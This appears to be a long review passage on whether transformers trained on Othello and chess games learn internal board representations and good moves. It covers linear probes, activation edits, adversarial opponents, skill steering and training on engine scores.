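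Until Nanda and colleagues tried different labels, the failure of the linear probes was evidence that the network had no simple representation of the board. They describe the mistake in choosing the original labels as "projecting our preconceptions", and give a similar example from physics. A network that calculates gravitational force might store the square of the distance between two objects, because Newton's law uses the square. A linear probe for distance would then fit poorly, even though the distance can be calculated from its square.

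Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that a network's way of representing the world might be very difficult to translate into human terms. In Othello, the translation only required reversing the two colours on alternate turns. The network used different categories from the ones people had looked for, but they carried the same information. Someone still had to think of the translation, and could confirm it only because a program can compute the true board. A researcher looking for a model's representation of honesty would have no such program to check a guess against.

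### Altering the board inside the network

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the reasoning behind these experiments with a story. You call out the moves of an Othello game, and something that can't see your board begins to call out legal next moves. You then discover a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the position in your game. You would naturally conclude that the caller uses the seeds to keep track of the game. To check, you could swap one of the seeds and listen for whether the next call is legal on your board or on the altered grid.

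Li and colleagues changed one square in the model's internal representation of the board and left the list of moves alone. In one example that they followed through the network, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after the first edit, and it took further edits to make the change last. They got the best results by repeating the edit through the last five layers.

The predictions were scored against the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, the error was the number of illegal moves among the network's eight most probable moves, plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Each wrong move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one. Over 1,000 positions, the average error was 2.68 without the edit, or about 1.3 wrong moves per position, and 0.12 with it, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

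Another 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can reach. On these boards, the edit reduced the average error from 2.59 to 0.06. This is a harder test because the network could not have learned from training examples which moves to predict on them. It seems to have applied something like the rule for legal moves to whatever board its activations represented.

The method of editing leaves some room for doubt. It searches step by step for activations that give the probe the desired reading, and a search like that can produce activations unlike anything the network normally computes. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with a single addition at each layer,

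h′ = h + αp,

where h is the list of activations, p is the direction their linear probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. This worked as well as the search for flipping a disc, with an average error of 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty". Judged against the board without that disc, the average error fell from 2.73 to 0.02. A probe that had picked up some accidental correlate of the board would be unlikely to supply directions that work this well.

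Li and colleagues also tested which squares matter for a particular prediction. They edited the network's representation of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. The squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal, such as the enemy discs it would trap and the friendly disc at the far end of the line.

### Chess games between real players

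Random Othello games are unusually favourable for learning the board, because they cover every kind of position and a network only has to predict which moves are legal. When Li and colleagues trained a network on about 130,000 games between people, the same techniques worked much less well. This left open the possibility that networks need huge sets of artificial games to learn good representations of a board.

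Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. His networks read each game in the usual notation, one character at a time, and learned to predict the next character. They had to learn that "Nf3" is a unit, as well as which knight could make the move. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, produced legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't just repeating games from training.

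Karvonen trained linear probes to identify each square as empty or as holding one of either side's six types of piece. He adopted the relative labels from Othello, with separate probes for white's turns and black's turns. On 10,000 test games, the best probe identified 99.6% of squares correctly, which is about one error in every four boards. His earlier probes, which used the labels "white" and "black" on all turns, got only 86%.

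A probe on the untrained network correctly identified about 75% of squares, partly because at least half of a chess board is always empty. Results for individual pieces better show the difference between the trained and untrained networks. For the opponent's knights, probes scored 0.99 on the trained network and 0.47 on the untrained one. This score combines the share of knights a probe found with the share of its finds that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

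Karvonen then deleted pieces from the network's internal board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, and had the altered network produce five moves. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. The share was low without the edit mostly because the network kept moving the piece that should have been missing.

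Part of this improvement could have occurred because the edit stopped the network from moving the removed piece. That would raise the share of legal moves even if the network did not represent the square as empty. But Karvonen also checked the edited network's moves against the original board, and only 85.4% were legal there. So at least 6.6% of the moves, about one in 15, were legal only because the piece was gone. In his example, the edit removes a pawn on c2, and the queen can then move to c2. This is good evidence that the network treated the square as empty at least some of the time.

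The edits were less precise than in Othello. About 8% of moves were still illegal on the altered board, and removing the c2 pawn from the network's internal board also made the positions of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen chose the strength of the edit separately for each board position, about 98% of moves were legal. That figure is an upper limit, because he chose each strength by checking whether it worked. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn a usable internal board from games that people played. The same network also learned to estimate the players' skill.

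### Seven language models and the 99% figure

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes follow-up work that found linear representations of the Othello board even in networks with one layer and one attention head, though they were stronger in deeper networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, the largest with about 7 billion weights: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time.

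Pretraining on ordinary text helped little and often slowed the models' learning of the game. After training on 200,000 random games, 21.2% of the predictions from a Flan-T5 without pretraining were illegal, compared with 45% from a pretrained one. The models also made more errors when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% even after training on all the games.

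Yuan and Søgaard were dissatisfied with probes, partly because 64 separate probes don't show how a network arranges the squares relative to each other, so they compared the networks with each other instead. They ran two models on the same games, took the activations from the last layer of each, and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the other model's activations. Cosine similarity is 100% when two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0% when they are at right angles.

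The "supervised" version of the procedure is given pairs of activations, one from each model, that come from the same point in the same game. The "unsupervised" version, which isn't given these pairs, first searches for a map whose output a second network can't distinguish from the other model's activations, then refines the map by matching the closest pairs. A high similarity in the unsupervised version means that the two models have arranged their activations in much the same way.

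The paper's abstract reports "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding", which Yuan and Søgaard interpret as the ability to identify the right positions on a board. The detailed results give cosine similarities between pairs of models, not the share of squares that a model gets right, which is what the 99.6% from the probes measures. In the unsupervised version, these similarities range from 72.6% to 97.2% for models trained on random games, and none reaches 99%. The procedure never compares a model's activations with the true board.

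The similarities also call for caution because each model in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, the models' top moves were still illegal between 27% and 38% of the time. Two such models could resemble each other because both represent how far the game has gone and which squares players have used, even if neither represents the colours of the discs.

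The error rates in Yuan and Søgaard's study show that many kinds of language model can learn Othello's legal moves. In the two examples they illustrate, the square whose internal representation most resembled that of the predicted move was next to it on the board, which suggests that the models had learned some of the layout. Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence for a world model considerably stronger than the earlier evidence, but the probes and edits remain better evidence that a network represents the current position, because they test that claim against a board the experimenter knows.

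### Does the network rely on what the probes find?

Even if every probe result for Othello and chess is correct, the networks could be computing the board as a by-product and predicting moves without using it.

This is hard to believe as a complete explanation, because after the edits the Othello network predicted the legal moves for a board that contradicted the list of moves it had received. Some edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, and those results are especially difficult to explain unless the network uses its representation of the discs to work out which moves are legal.

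An edit may change more than the researcher intended, since the same activations can carry several kinds of information. *Representation in large language models* describes a control proposed by Harding, which is to check that probes for other properties give the same readings after the edit as before. This control would detect side effects like the less distinct pawns in Karvonen's experiment. That side effect complicates his result, but it doesn't explain why the edited network moved pieces onto squares that were empty only on the altered board.

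The experiments therefore support the claims that these networks represent the board and that the representation affects their predictions. They don't show that every prediction depends on a complete representation of the board, or that a network would use the board for anything besides predicting moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models that nearly always predicted legal Othello moves did not use the board when they had to learn new tasks.

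## Is it the board they track, or only as much of it as the next move needs?

People who train a network on lists of moves may hope that it learns the state of the board, but the training loss depends only on how well it predicts the next move. If a disc doesn't affect that prediction, the network can lose track of it without increasing the loss. So the designers' goal can differ from the training objective even here, where the data contains only legal moves and no human ratings.

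For example, Black can open an Othello game with F4 or E3. Either move turns the white disc on E4 black, leaving D5 as the only white disc. White's reply must trap black discs between the new disc and D5. Neither F4 nor E3 is in line with D5, so White has the same three replies to both openings.

| Moves so far | Black discs | White discs | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4 | D4, E4, E5, F4 | D5 | D3, F3, F5 |
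| E3 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D5 | D3, F3, F5 |
| F4, F3, E3 | D4, E3, E4, E5, F4 | D5, F3 | D3, F5 |
| E3, F3, F4 | D4, E3, E4, E5, F4 | D5, F3 | D3, F5 |

A network that confused the boards in the first two rows would still predict white's replies perfectly, but the difference matters one move later. If white plays F3, black can play E3 or F2 after the F4 opening, and F4 or G3 after the E3 opening (C5 and D6 are legal in both). However, Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, and can look back over the whole list of moves at every step. It could ignore the difference when predicting white's reply and work it out from the list a move later.

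The bottom two rows show the reverse case, in which two lists of moves lead to the same board.

### Small tasks that depend only on the board

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, introduced a test that compares pairs of both kinds. The test measures a network's inductive bias, its tendency to extend a few examples in one way instead of another.

The researchers toss a coin for each board to label it 0 or 1, so two lists of moves that lead to the same board always have the same label. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists and record its answers for other lists. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original network with new coin tosses. Then they look at which lists get the same answer as each other time after time. They don't mark the answers right or wrong, because the label of a board that wasn't among the examples is random.

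Let φ(x) be the board that a list of moves x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned network's answer for that list. The two measures are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

averaged over the 100 sets of coin tosses. R-IB measures whether the network treats equal boards alike, and D-IB whether it treats different boards differently. A network that relied on the board should always give the same answer for "F4, F3, E3" and "E3, F3, F4". Its answers for "F4" and "E3" should agree only about half the time, as two coin tosses do. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They needed both because a network that answered 0 to everything would have a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB.

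They tested a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games, whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 on R-IB, which measures how well a network treats equal boards alike, and 0.62 on D-IB, which measures how well it tells different boards apart. The same kind of network with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had made the transformer no better on R-IB and worse on D-IB. In four other kinds of network, training on games raised R-IB but lowered D-IB.

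Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. They divided the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves, like the boards after F4 and E3, and those with different legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second, and all five kinds of network had a lower D-IB for the first group. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. When it got some discs wrong, the board it output often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

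The networks lean towards the set of legal moves, but this explains little of the low D-IB. The transformer's score over all pairs of different boards was almost identical to its score for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs like F4 and E3 made up only a tiny share of the comparisons. The network was also confusing boards that allow different moves. Boards with the same legal moves also tend to share most of their discs, so a network that grouped boards by general resemblance would show a gap too.

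The scores also depend on the number of labelled examples per task. With 10 instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB 0.36. With 500, they were 0.58 and 0.85. All the test positions came from the first ten moves of openings that lead to a single board, so the experiment gives little evidence about the middle of a game.

Another result in the same paper supports the view that the network tracks the whole board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to judge which colour had more discs, which depends on every disc, including those that don't affect the next move. The transformer that had already learned Othello got 95.6% of answers right, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights, and it also did better on two similar tasks. This suggests that the pretrained network had learned enough about the discs' colours to help with a new question, even though it didn't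 rely on the board when fitting coin tosses.

### Many small rules

Nanda and colleagues left open how Othello-GPT works out the colours of the discs without going through the game in order. In 2024, other researchers tentatively concluded that the model uses many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one of their examples, a neuron (a unit that outputs one number) in the second layer. It responds when a player has just filled A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

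This guess is reasonable, but the rules of Othello don't guarantee it. The move to A4 might have trapped discs only in column A, so that nothing in row 4 flipped, and other neurons then have to cancel the guess. The 2024 researchers found that the network's representation of the board often strengthened and weakened as it passed through the layers, as you would expect if many rules partly correct each other. They couldn't rule out that the network also contained a single, more compact method.

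Aditya Singh, Zihang Wen and colleagues automated the search for rule-based neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether C4 is empty. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The remaining neurons may follow longer rules, or no rule that a person could state.

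To check that the rules mattered, the team chose a line of discs that can make a particular move legal and switched off the neurons whose trees matched that line. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. However, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the positions where the chosen line made it legal, so the network must have had other ways of detecting that it was legal.

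A large enough collection of local rules can add up to the exact rules of the game. There are 960 lines of discs that could make a move legal, counting every starting square, direction and length: 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, minus 76 that start on the four central squares, where nobody can play. A single layer of Othello-GPT has more than twice that many neurons. Since eight layers can't repeat one general step as often as a long game would require, a complete list of special cases may be a natural way for the network to apply a general rule. Finding local rules doesn't show that the list is complete, so researchers also have to look for positions where the rules fail.

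### Championship games and random games

Li and colleagues' probes worked much worse on a network trained on championship games than on the one trained on random games. Many legal moves are so bad that strong players almost never make them, so a network can predict the next move in their games well without working out whether those moves are legal.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the informal account that preceded the 2023 paper, Nanda suggested that the network trained on random games had room for an elaborate representation of the board because it had no other task. Readers disagreed about what to conclude from the championship network. One argued that a perfect player would discard everything that doesn't affect the result. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, for example, the player would learn to press it and learn nothing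 else about the game. Another replied that real training stops long before a network becomes perfect, so we should ask which internal methods training tends to produce along the way. The championship network also learned to predict people's moves and was never rewarded for winning, so an argument about perfect players applies to it only loosely.

A simpler possible explanation is that the championship network had learned from far fewer games, about 130,000 compared with 20 million. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) kept the number of games equal, though in chess. They trained one network on 500,000 high-quality games and another on 500,000 games of random legal moves. Linear probes read 90% of squares correctly in the first network and 84% in the second. Without the squares correctly read as empty, the figures are 75% and 60%.

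Random chess games run longer and reach stranger positions, so the second network's board may have been harder to probe. Still, the result counts against the idea that skilled play necessarily produces a worse board. Karvonen's accurate probes on 16 million Lichess games are also evidence against it. The championship network's board may have been poor mostly because the network was trained on too few games.

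### Steering chess networks into illegal moves

In their main experiment, Balogh and Jelasity searched for positions where a chess network makes illegal moves. They trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

For each network, they took 1,000 openings of ten moves from its training games and continued them. The network played black and always chose its most probable move. An opponent played white and always made legal moves. The opponent succeeded if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. The five opponents chose their moves in different ways:

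- at random;
- by taking the legal move to which the network gave the highest probability;
- by taking the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability;
- by taking the move after which a probe would misread the board most badly;
- by taking the move after which the network would give the highest probability to some illegal reply.

The table gives results for two networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next token. One learned from 10 million random games and the other from 16 million Lichess games.

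| How the opponent chose moves | Random-game network: any failure | Random-game network: illegal move | Lichess network: any failure | Lichess network after 60 random moves: any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 9% | 11% | 50% |
| Most probable | 17% | 6% | 29% | 35% |
| Least probable | 52% | 26% | about 7% | 37% |
| Worst for the probe | 54% | 13% | about 6% | 25% |
| Most likely to draw an illegal reply | 97% | 45% | about 39% | 86% |

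On ordinary games, the random-game network made about one illegal move in 700. If such errors occurred independently, about 9% of games in which it made 70 moves would contain at least one. The random opponent induced an illegal move at the same rate. The opponent that searched for illegal replies succeeded five times as often, so the errors are concentrated in positions that a search can find.

The 97% figure overstates how poorly the network learned the rules. A little under half of those failures were illegal moves, and most of the others were false predictions that the game had ended. Against the random opponent, these two errors together account for well under half of the failures. Much of the remainder probably comes from games that ran past 150 moves, the longest in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity found that many of the networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that length.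 Those failures could be due to the unfamiliar length even if the network was still tracking the pieces.

False endings have a different explanation in the Lichess network. About 70% of its training games ended before the rules required it, usually because a player resigned. When the opponent played the network's own most probable moves, false endings were about seven times as common as illegal moves. Some of the false endings may have been good predictions of when a person would resign.

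The Lichess network at first seemed much sounder than the random-game network. Balogh and Jelasity suspected this was because its sensible moves kept the game in familiar positions. They replaced the ten familiar moves at the start with random legal ones. With 20 random moves, the most effective opponent's success rate rose from about 39% to 67%, and with 60 it reached 86%.

Another of their training methods gave the network every legal move as its target, instead of only the move played. This should remove any advantage from ignoring bad moves. With ten million random games, the average game against the most effective opponent lasted 81 moves instead of 52, but the network still made illegal moves about as often.

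### Do the chess networks use the board that a probe reads?

If a network chose its moves using the board that a probe can read, then positions that confuse the probe should also produce illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity designed their fourth opponent to test this. It made the probes much less accurate, but it was often less effective than random play at causing illegal moves. When the random-game network did make an illegal move against this opponent, the move would have been legal on the board the probe decoded only 14% of the time. So the errors in the probe's board can't explain most of these illegal moves.

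Balogh and Jelasity concluded that in most of their networks the boards the probes read have "no causal role in next token prediction". In Othello, by contrast, Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024) reports almost perfect results from editing the board with linear probes. Karvonen's edits also changed a chess network's moves.

The location of the probes may help reconcile the results. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, where the network has little left to do except turn its activations into a move. Earlier layers may have already used the board. Balogh and Jelasity also report that the changes to the last layer's activations that would improve the board reading are almost at right angles to those that would improve the move prediction. But each list of activations has 768 numbers, and two random directions in a space that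 large are also almost at right angles.

The kind of illegal move also matters, because a network that moves a piece from an empty square clearly has the board wrong, while one that overlooks a check may have the right board and apply the rules badly. Even a player who knows where every piece stands must also make sure that a move doesn't leave the king open to capture. Some of the most common errors involved pieces that couldn't move, for instance because they were blocked or couldn't stop a check.

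In the most informative part of the experiment, Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to output the board from the last layer as well as predict the next move. For the network trained on ten million random games, this raised the accuracy of the board reading from 95.5% to practically 100%. The most effective opponent still succeeded in 98% of games, compared with 97% before. The moves were no more reliable, so here, at least, the network made little or no use of the almost perfect board in its last layer. A reader of Nanda's post had suggested a related plan, to train a network on legal moves first, freeze it, and add new layers that learn to play well. The objection was that the new layers might ignore the board if they found simpler rules of thumb.

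### When the board is the training target

A network might track the board more reliably if it were trained only to output the board. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks on ten million Lichess games to output the full position after every move. They counted a prediction as correct only if all 75 parts were right, which is much stricter than counting correct squares. The parts are the 64 squares, whose turn it is, which special moves are still available, and two counters that record the number of moves.

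The largest networks, with about 35 to 43 million weights, gave the exact position 99.95% to 99.99% of the time in new games between people. When Walker and Lyons tested them on random legal games cut to the same lengths as the human ones, accuracy fell to between 96.6% and 99.0%. On full-length random games, the best network was right about 80% of the time, and another fell to 61.2% from 98.7% on the shortened games.

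Among the smaller networks, transformers did considerably worse than recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and update a running summary of the game. This fits the idea that a transformer must make up for its limited number of steps with many special cases, and a small one has less room for them. As the networks grew, the gap nearly disappeared in familiar games but remained in random ones.

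Walker and Lyons did not train a comparable network to predict moves, so their results can't show how much of the accuracy comes from changing the target. They do show that a correct and complete target isn't enough, because the networks made more mistakes in positions unlike those that people reach, even though every training label was the true position. A designer who wants a network to track the whole board therefore faces two separate problems. The training signal may not require the whole board, and the training games may not cover the cases where it matters.

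### Is a patchy world model still a world model?

Even if all these results hold, there is a good case that a patchy world model is still a world model. Balogh and Jelasity call a network unsound if even one legal sequence of moves leads it to an illegal prediction, and a chess player who once overlooked a check would fail by that standard. Attackers have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into odd positions, but it would be strange to conclude that those programs have learned nothing about Go. The edits to Othello-GPT are still strong evidence that it represents much of the board.

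The errors in the world model are not spread evenly, so a network's accuracy on ordinary games can be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. The Lichess network made legal moves 99.85% of the time on ordinary games, but it failed in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves and continued against the most effective opponent.

A model trained on human ratings could have gaps for the same reasons. When raters can't tell whether an answer is true, training doesn't reward the model for tracking whether it is, though the model may have learned to do so from other text. Testing it on ordinary questions would reveal as little about those gaps as legal-move rates did about the gaps in the chess networks.

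How much a gap matters also depends on what people later use the network for. A network that doesn't distinguish the board after F4 from the board after E3 can still predict white's reply, but it can't be used to find out where black's discs are.

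## Do they learn which moves are good, or which moves their source would choose?

A network could track every piece on the board and still choose bad moves. Which moves it learns to choose depends on what its training data records. Researchers have mainly used three kinds of record: the moves people played, a chess engine's score for each move, and the results of games. In each case the network could learn how good a move is, or how a particular source plays or scores it. The source might be a crowd of players on a website, an engine that gets a twentieth of a second per move, or an earlier copy of the network.

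### A chess network that estimates who is playing

Grandmasters play strong moves more often than beginners do, so a network trained to predict people's moves can lower its loss by estimating the players' skill. Karvonen looked for such an estimate in the networks he had trained on Lichess games without player ratings.

He first trained a linear probe to predict the white player's Elo rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a crude guess would be fairly close. So he then had the probe distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, which was a clearer test. It was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one.

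To find out whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players. He subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players' to get the skill vector. While the network played, he added a multiple of this vector to the activations in several layers, or subtracted it to see whether play got worse. The opponent was the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300. The table gives the network's score over 5,000 games in each condition.

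| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Karvonen's headline result, that the vector improved the win rate by up to 2.6 times, comes from games that began with 20 random moves. By the Elo formula, the vector added about 230 points in those games but only about 23 in games from the normal starting position.

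Karvonen argues that 20 random moves look like those of very weak players, so the network then predicts weak moves. His probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games that started with random moves as low in skill, which supports this explanation. Adding the vector changes the network's estimate of the players' skill, and the network then plays more of the good moves it could already find. The vector has less room to improve play in normal games, because the average rating in the training data was 1690, above the strength the network had reached.

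Random moves also produce unfamiliar positions, where the network might play badly whatever it estimated about the players. That probably explains some of the drop, but it can't explain why changing the estimate restored so much of the strength. Bad luck in the starting positions can't explain the drop, because random moves favour each side about equally often. A player who normally scores 70% should therefore still score above 50%.

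The improvement is stronger evidence than the decline from subtracting the vector, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, but damage rarely makes it play better. A vector taken from the probe also improved play, raising the score to 42.2%, so the network seems to use roughly the information that the probe reads.

This resembles the test of changing the rater while keeping the case the same. Karvonen kept the list of moves the same but changed the network's estimate of the players' skill, and the network chose better moves. So the network is at least partly predicting what players of that skill would do. When a game looks like a beginner's, it can still find better moves than the ones it plays, but predicting a beginner's moves doesn't require them.

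### How a copy can play better than the players it copied

A network that imitates players can also be stronger than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with about 50 million weights on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the network. The training data contained each game as text, with no information about ratings.

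Whether such a network beats its teachers depends on how it turns probabilities into moves. It can pick each move with the probability it has learned, so that a move with a 20% probability comes up a fifth of the time. Suppose k players contributed equally to the training data and the network has learned the average of their choices perfectly. If R is the average quality of a player's moves over some set of positions, then

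R(network) = (R(player 1) + … + R(player k)) / k,

and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. A network that picks moves this way can match the best player only if all the players are equally good.

The alternative is to favour the most probable moves by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one close to 0 makes the network play its most probable move almost every time.

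Suppose 4 out of 10 players find the best move in a position. The other 6 might split evenly among three errors, or they might all make the same one. The table shows how often the network finds the best move.

| Temperature | Six players split over three errors | Six players share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the errors are scattered, the best move is the most common one even though most players miss it. The network then chooses it every time, which no individual player does. When more players share an error than find the best move, the same setting makes the network choose that error every time, so it does worse than a player picked at random. If 4 players in 10 find the best move, the network still chooses it when 3 of the other 6 agree on an error. If 4 agree, the two moves tie, and if 5 agree, the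 network always chooses the error.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a low temperature lets the network surpass its teachers in two cases. In one, a single player knows the best move but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each player is an expert on some positions and picks at random on the rest. If only one of five players is an expert on a position with 20 possible moves, the best move gets a probability of 24% and every other move gets 4%, so a low temperature favors the expert's move even though the other four players are guessing. Both proofs depend on the errors being random, so they don't cover raters who share a bias, such as a weakness for showy sacrifices.

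The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured these ratings in 300 games per setting against three levels of Stockfish. They had estimated the ratings of those levels by playing them against other chess programs on Lichess, so the networks' exact ratings are somewhat uncertain. But a gain of nearly 500 points over the cap of 1000 seems too large to attribute to calibration error.

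They also checked where the improvement came from. In 100 games by the network with the 1000 cap, they compared the moves it played at near-zero temperature with moves it might have played at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make a serious blunder that most of them would have avoided.

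The failure at the cap of 1500 has at least two possible explanations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who does the same. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in their data varied less as the cap rose. But moves could vary less because better players find the best move more often or because they share the same errors more often, and the measurement doesn't distinguish the two. Alternatively, networks of this size and training may be unable to play much better than 1500, however good their data is. The two networks that surpassed their caps both stopped near that level.

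A network can play better than the people it learned from just by predicting their moves well, so playing better doesn't show that it has learned which moves are good. The move most of these players would choose is a better guide to the best move than any one of them is, but it is still a fact about the players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues claim only that a low temperature removes errors, and present no evidence that it produces ideas an expert couldn't have had.

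### Learning from a chess engine's scores

A game record shows which moves the players chose, but not how good the alternatives were. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

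Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted these scores to a chance of winning with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

This is the logistic function also used in reward models. A lead of one pawn becomes 59%, three pawns 75%, and ten pawns 97.5%. They divided 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. Their largest network, a transformer with 270 million weights, takes a position and a legal move as input and predicts which bin the score falls into. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted score. Unlike Stockfish, it doesn't look ahead through possible replies.

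The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, well within grandmaster level. Against other programs it was rated only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores was rated 2713. By the Elo formula, a player rated 414 points below its opponent should score about 8%. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Most of its test positions had never appeared in training, so it had learned a way of estimating scores that carried over to new positions.

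Ruoss and colleagues also compared learning from scores with copying moves. They trained three small networks on the same positions, one to predict the score of each move, one to predict the score of each position, and one to copy Stockfish's top move. With the same number of training examples, both networks that learned scores were about 250 Elo points stronger than the one that copied moves. A player with that advantage should win about 81% of the available points.

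A likely reason is that a copied move gives little information about the others. Even if the second-best move is almost as good, a network that copies moves is penalised as heavily for choosing it as for giving away its queen, whereas scores distinguish a slightly worse move from a blunder. Ruoss and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the network learning to copy moves is trained only on the expert's choices, not the full range of moves.

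Even so, the network learned Stockfish's estimate of value, which is itself a proxy. It depends on the engine's evaluation and on how far it can search in a twentieth of a second. Giving Stockfish up to ten times as long per move made no consistent difference to how many puzzles a small network solved. At that size, the network's own mistakes seem to have mattered more than Stockfish's. Stockfish might still misjudge some types of position however long it runs. In a fortress, for example, one side has fewer or weaker pieces but the other can't break through, and looking ahead a limited number of moves doesn't show that the attack will never succeed.

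*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) gives an example in which the team's network finds the only move that reaches a fortress and evaluates the position as a draw. The team developed the network for Leela Chess Zero, an open project whose networks learn from games against themselves. A single example chosen by the developers is weak evidence that this training handles fortresses better. But in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an earlier Leela network that also played without looking ahead beat the best network trained on Stockfish's scores by about 120 Elo points. The Leela network also had a different design and received the game's history as input, so the gap may not be due to training alone.

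Both methods are still in use. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trains a network on Stockfish 17, a newer version of the engine. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a later Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search.

### When every move scores as winning

Ruoss and colleagues' network had trouble winning games it had almost won. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these reports to 100%, so a mate in three moves had the same label as a mate in thirty. Very large leads in material also had similar labels, since any lead above about 13 pawns falls into the top bin.

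A small version of the network could have forced mate in three with a knight move, but it played a different knight move that forced mate in five. Both moves had scored as certain wins, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary. The network doesn't remember its previous moves, so it may keep switching plans. Games that should have ended in a few moves went on, and sometimes ended in a draw or even a loss.

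Stockfish's scores were all correct here. If Stockfish took over after either knight move, it would win. The 100% label gives the move's value for a player who will finish the game properly, which the network didn't reliably do. Suppose the network has a 1% chance of throwing away the win on each move. If it finishes in 3 moves, it wins 97% of the time, but if it takes 40, it wins only 67% of the time. The quicker mate is better for such a player, but nothing in the training data indicated that.

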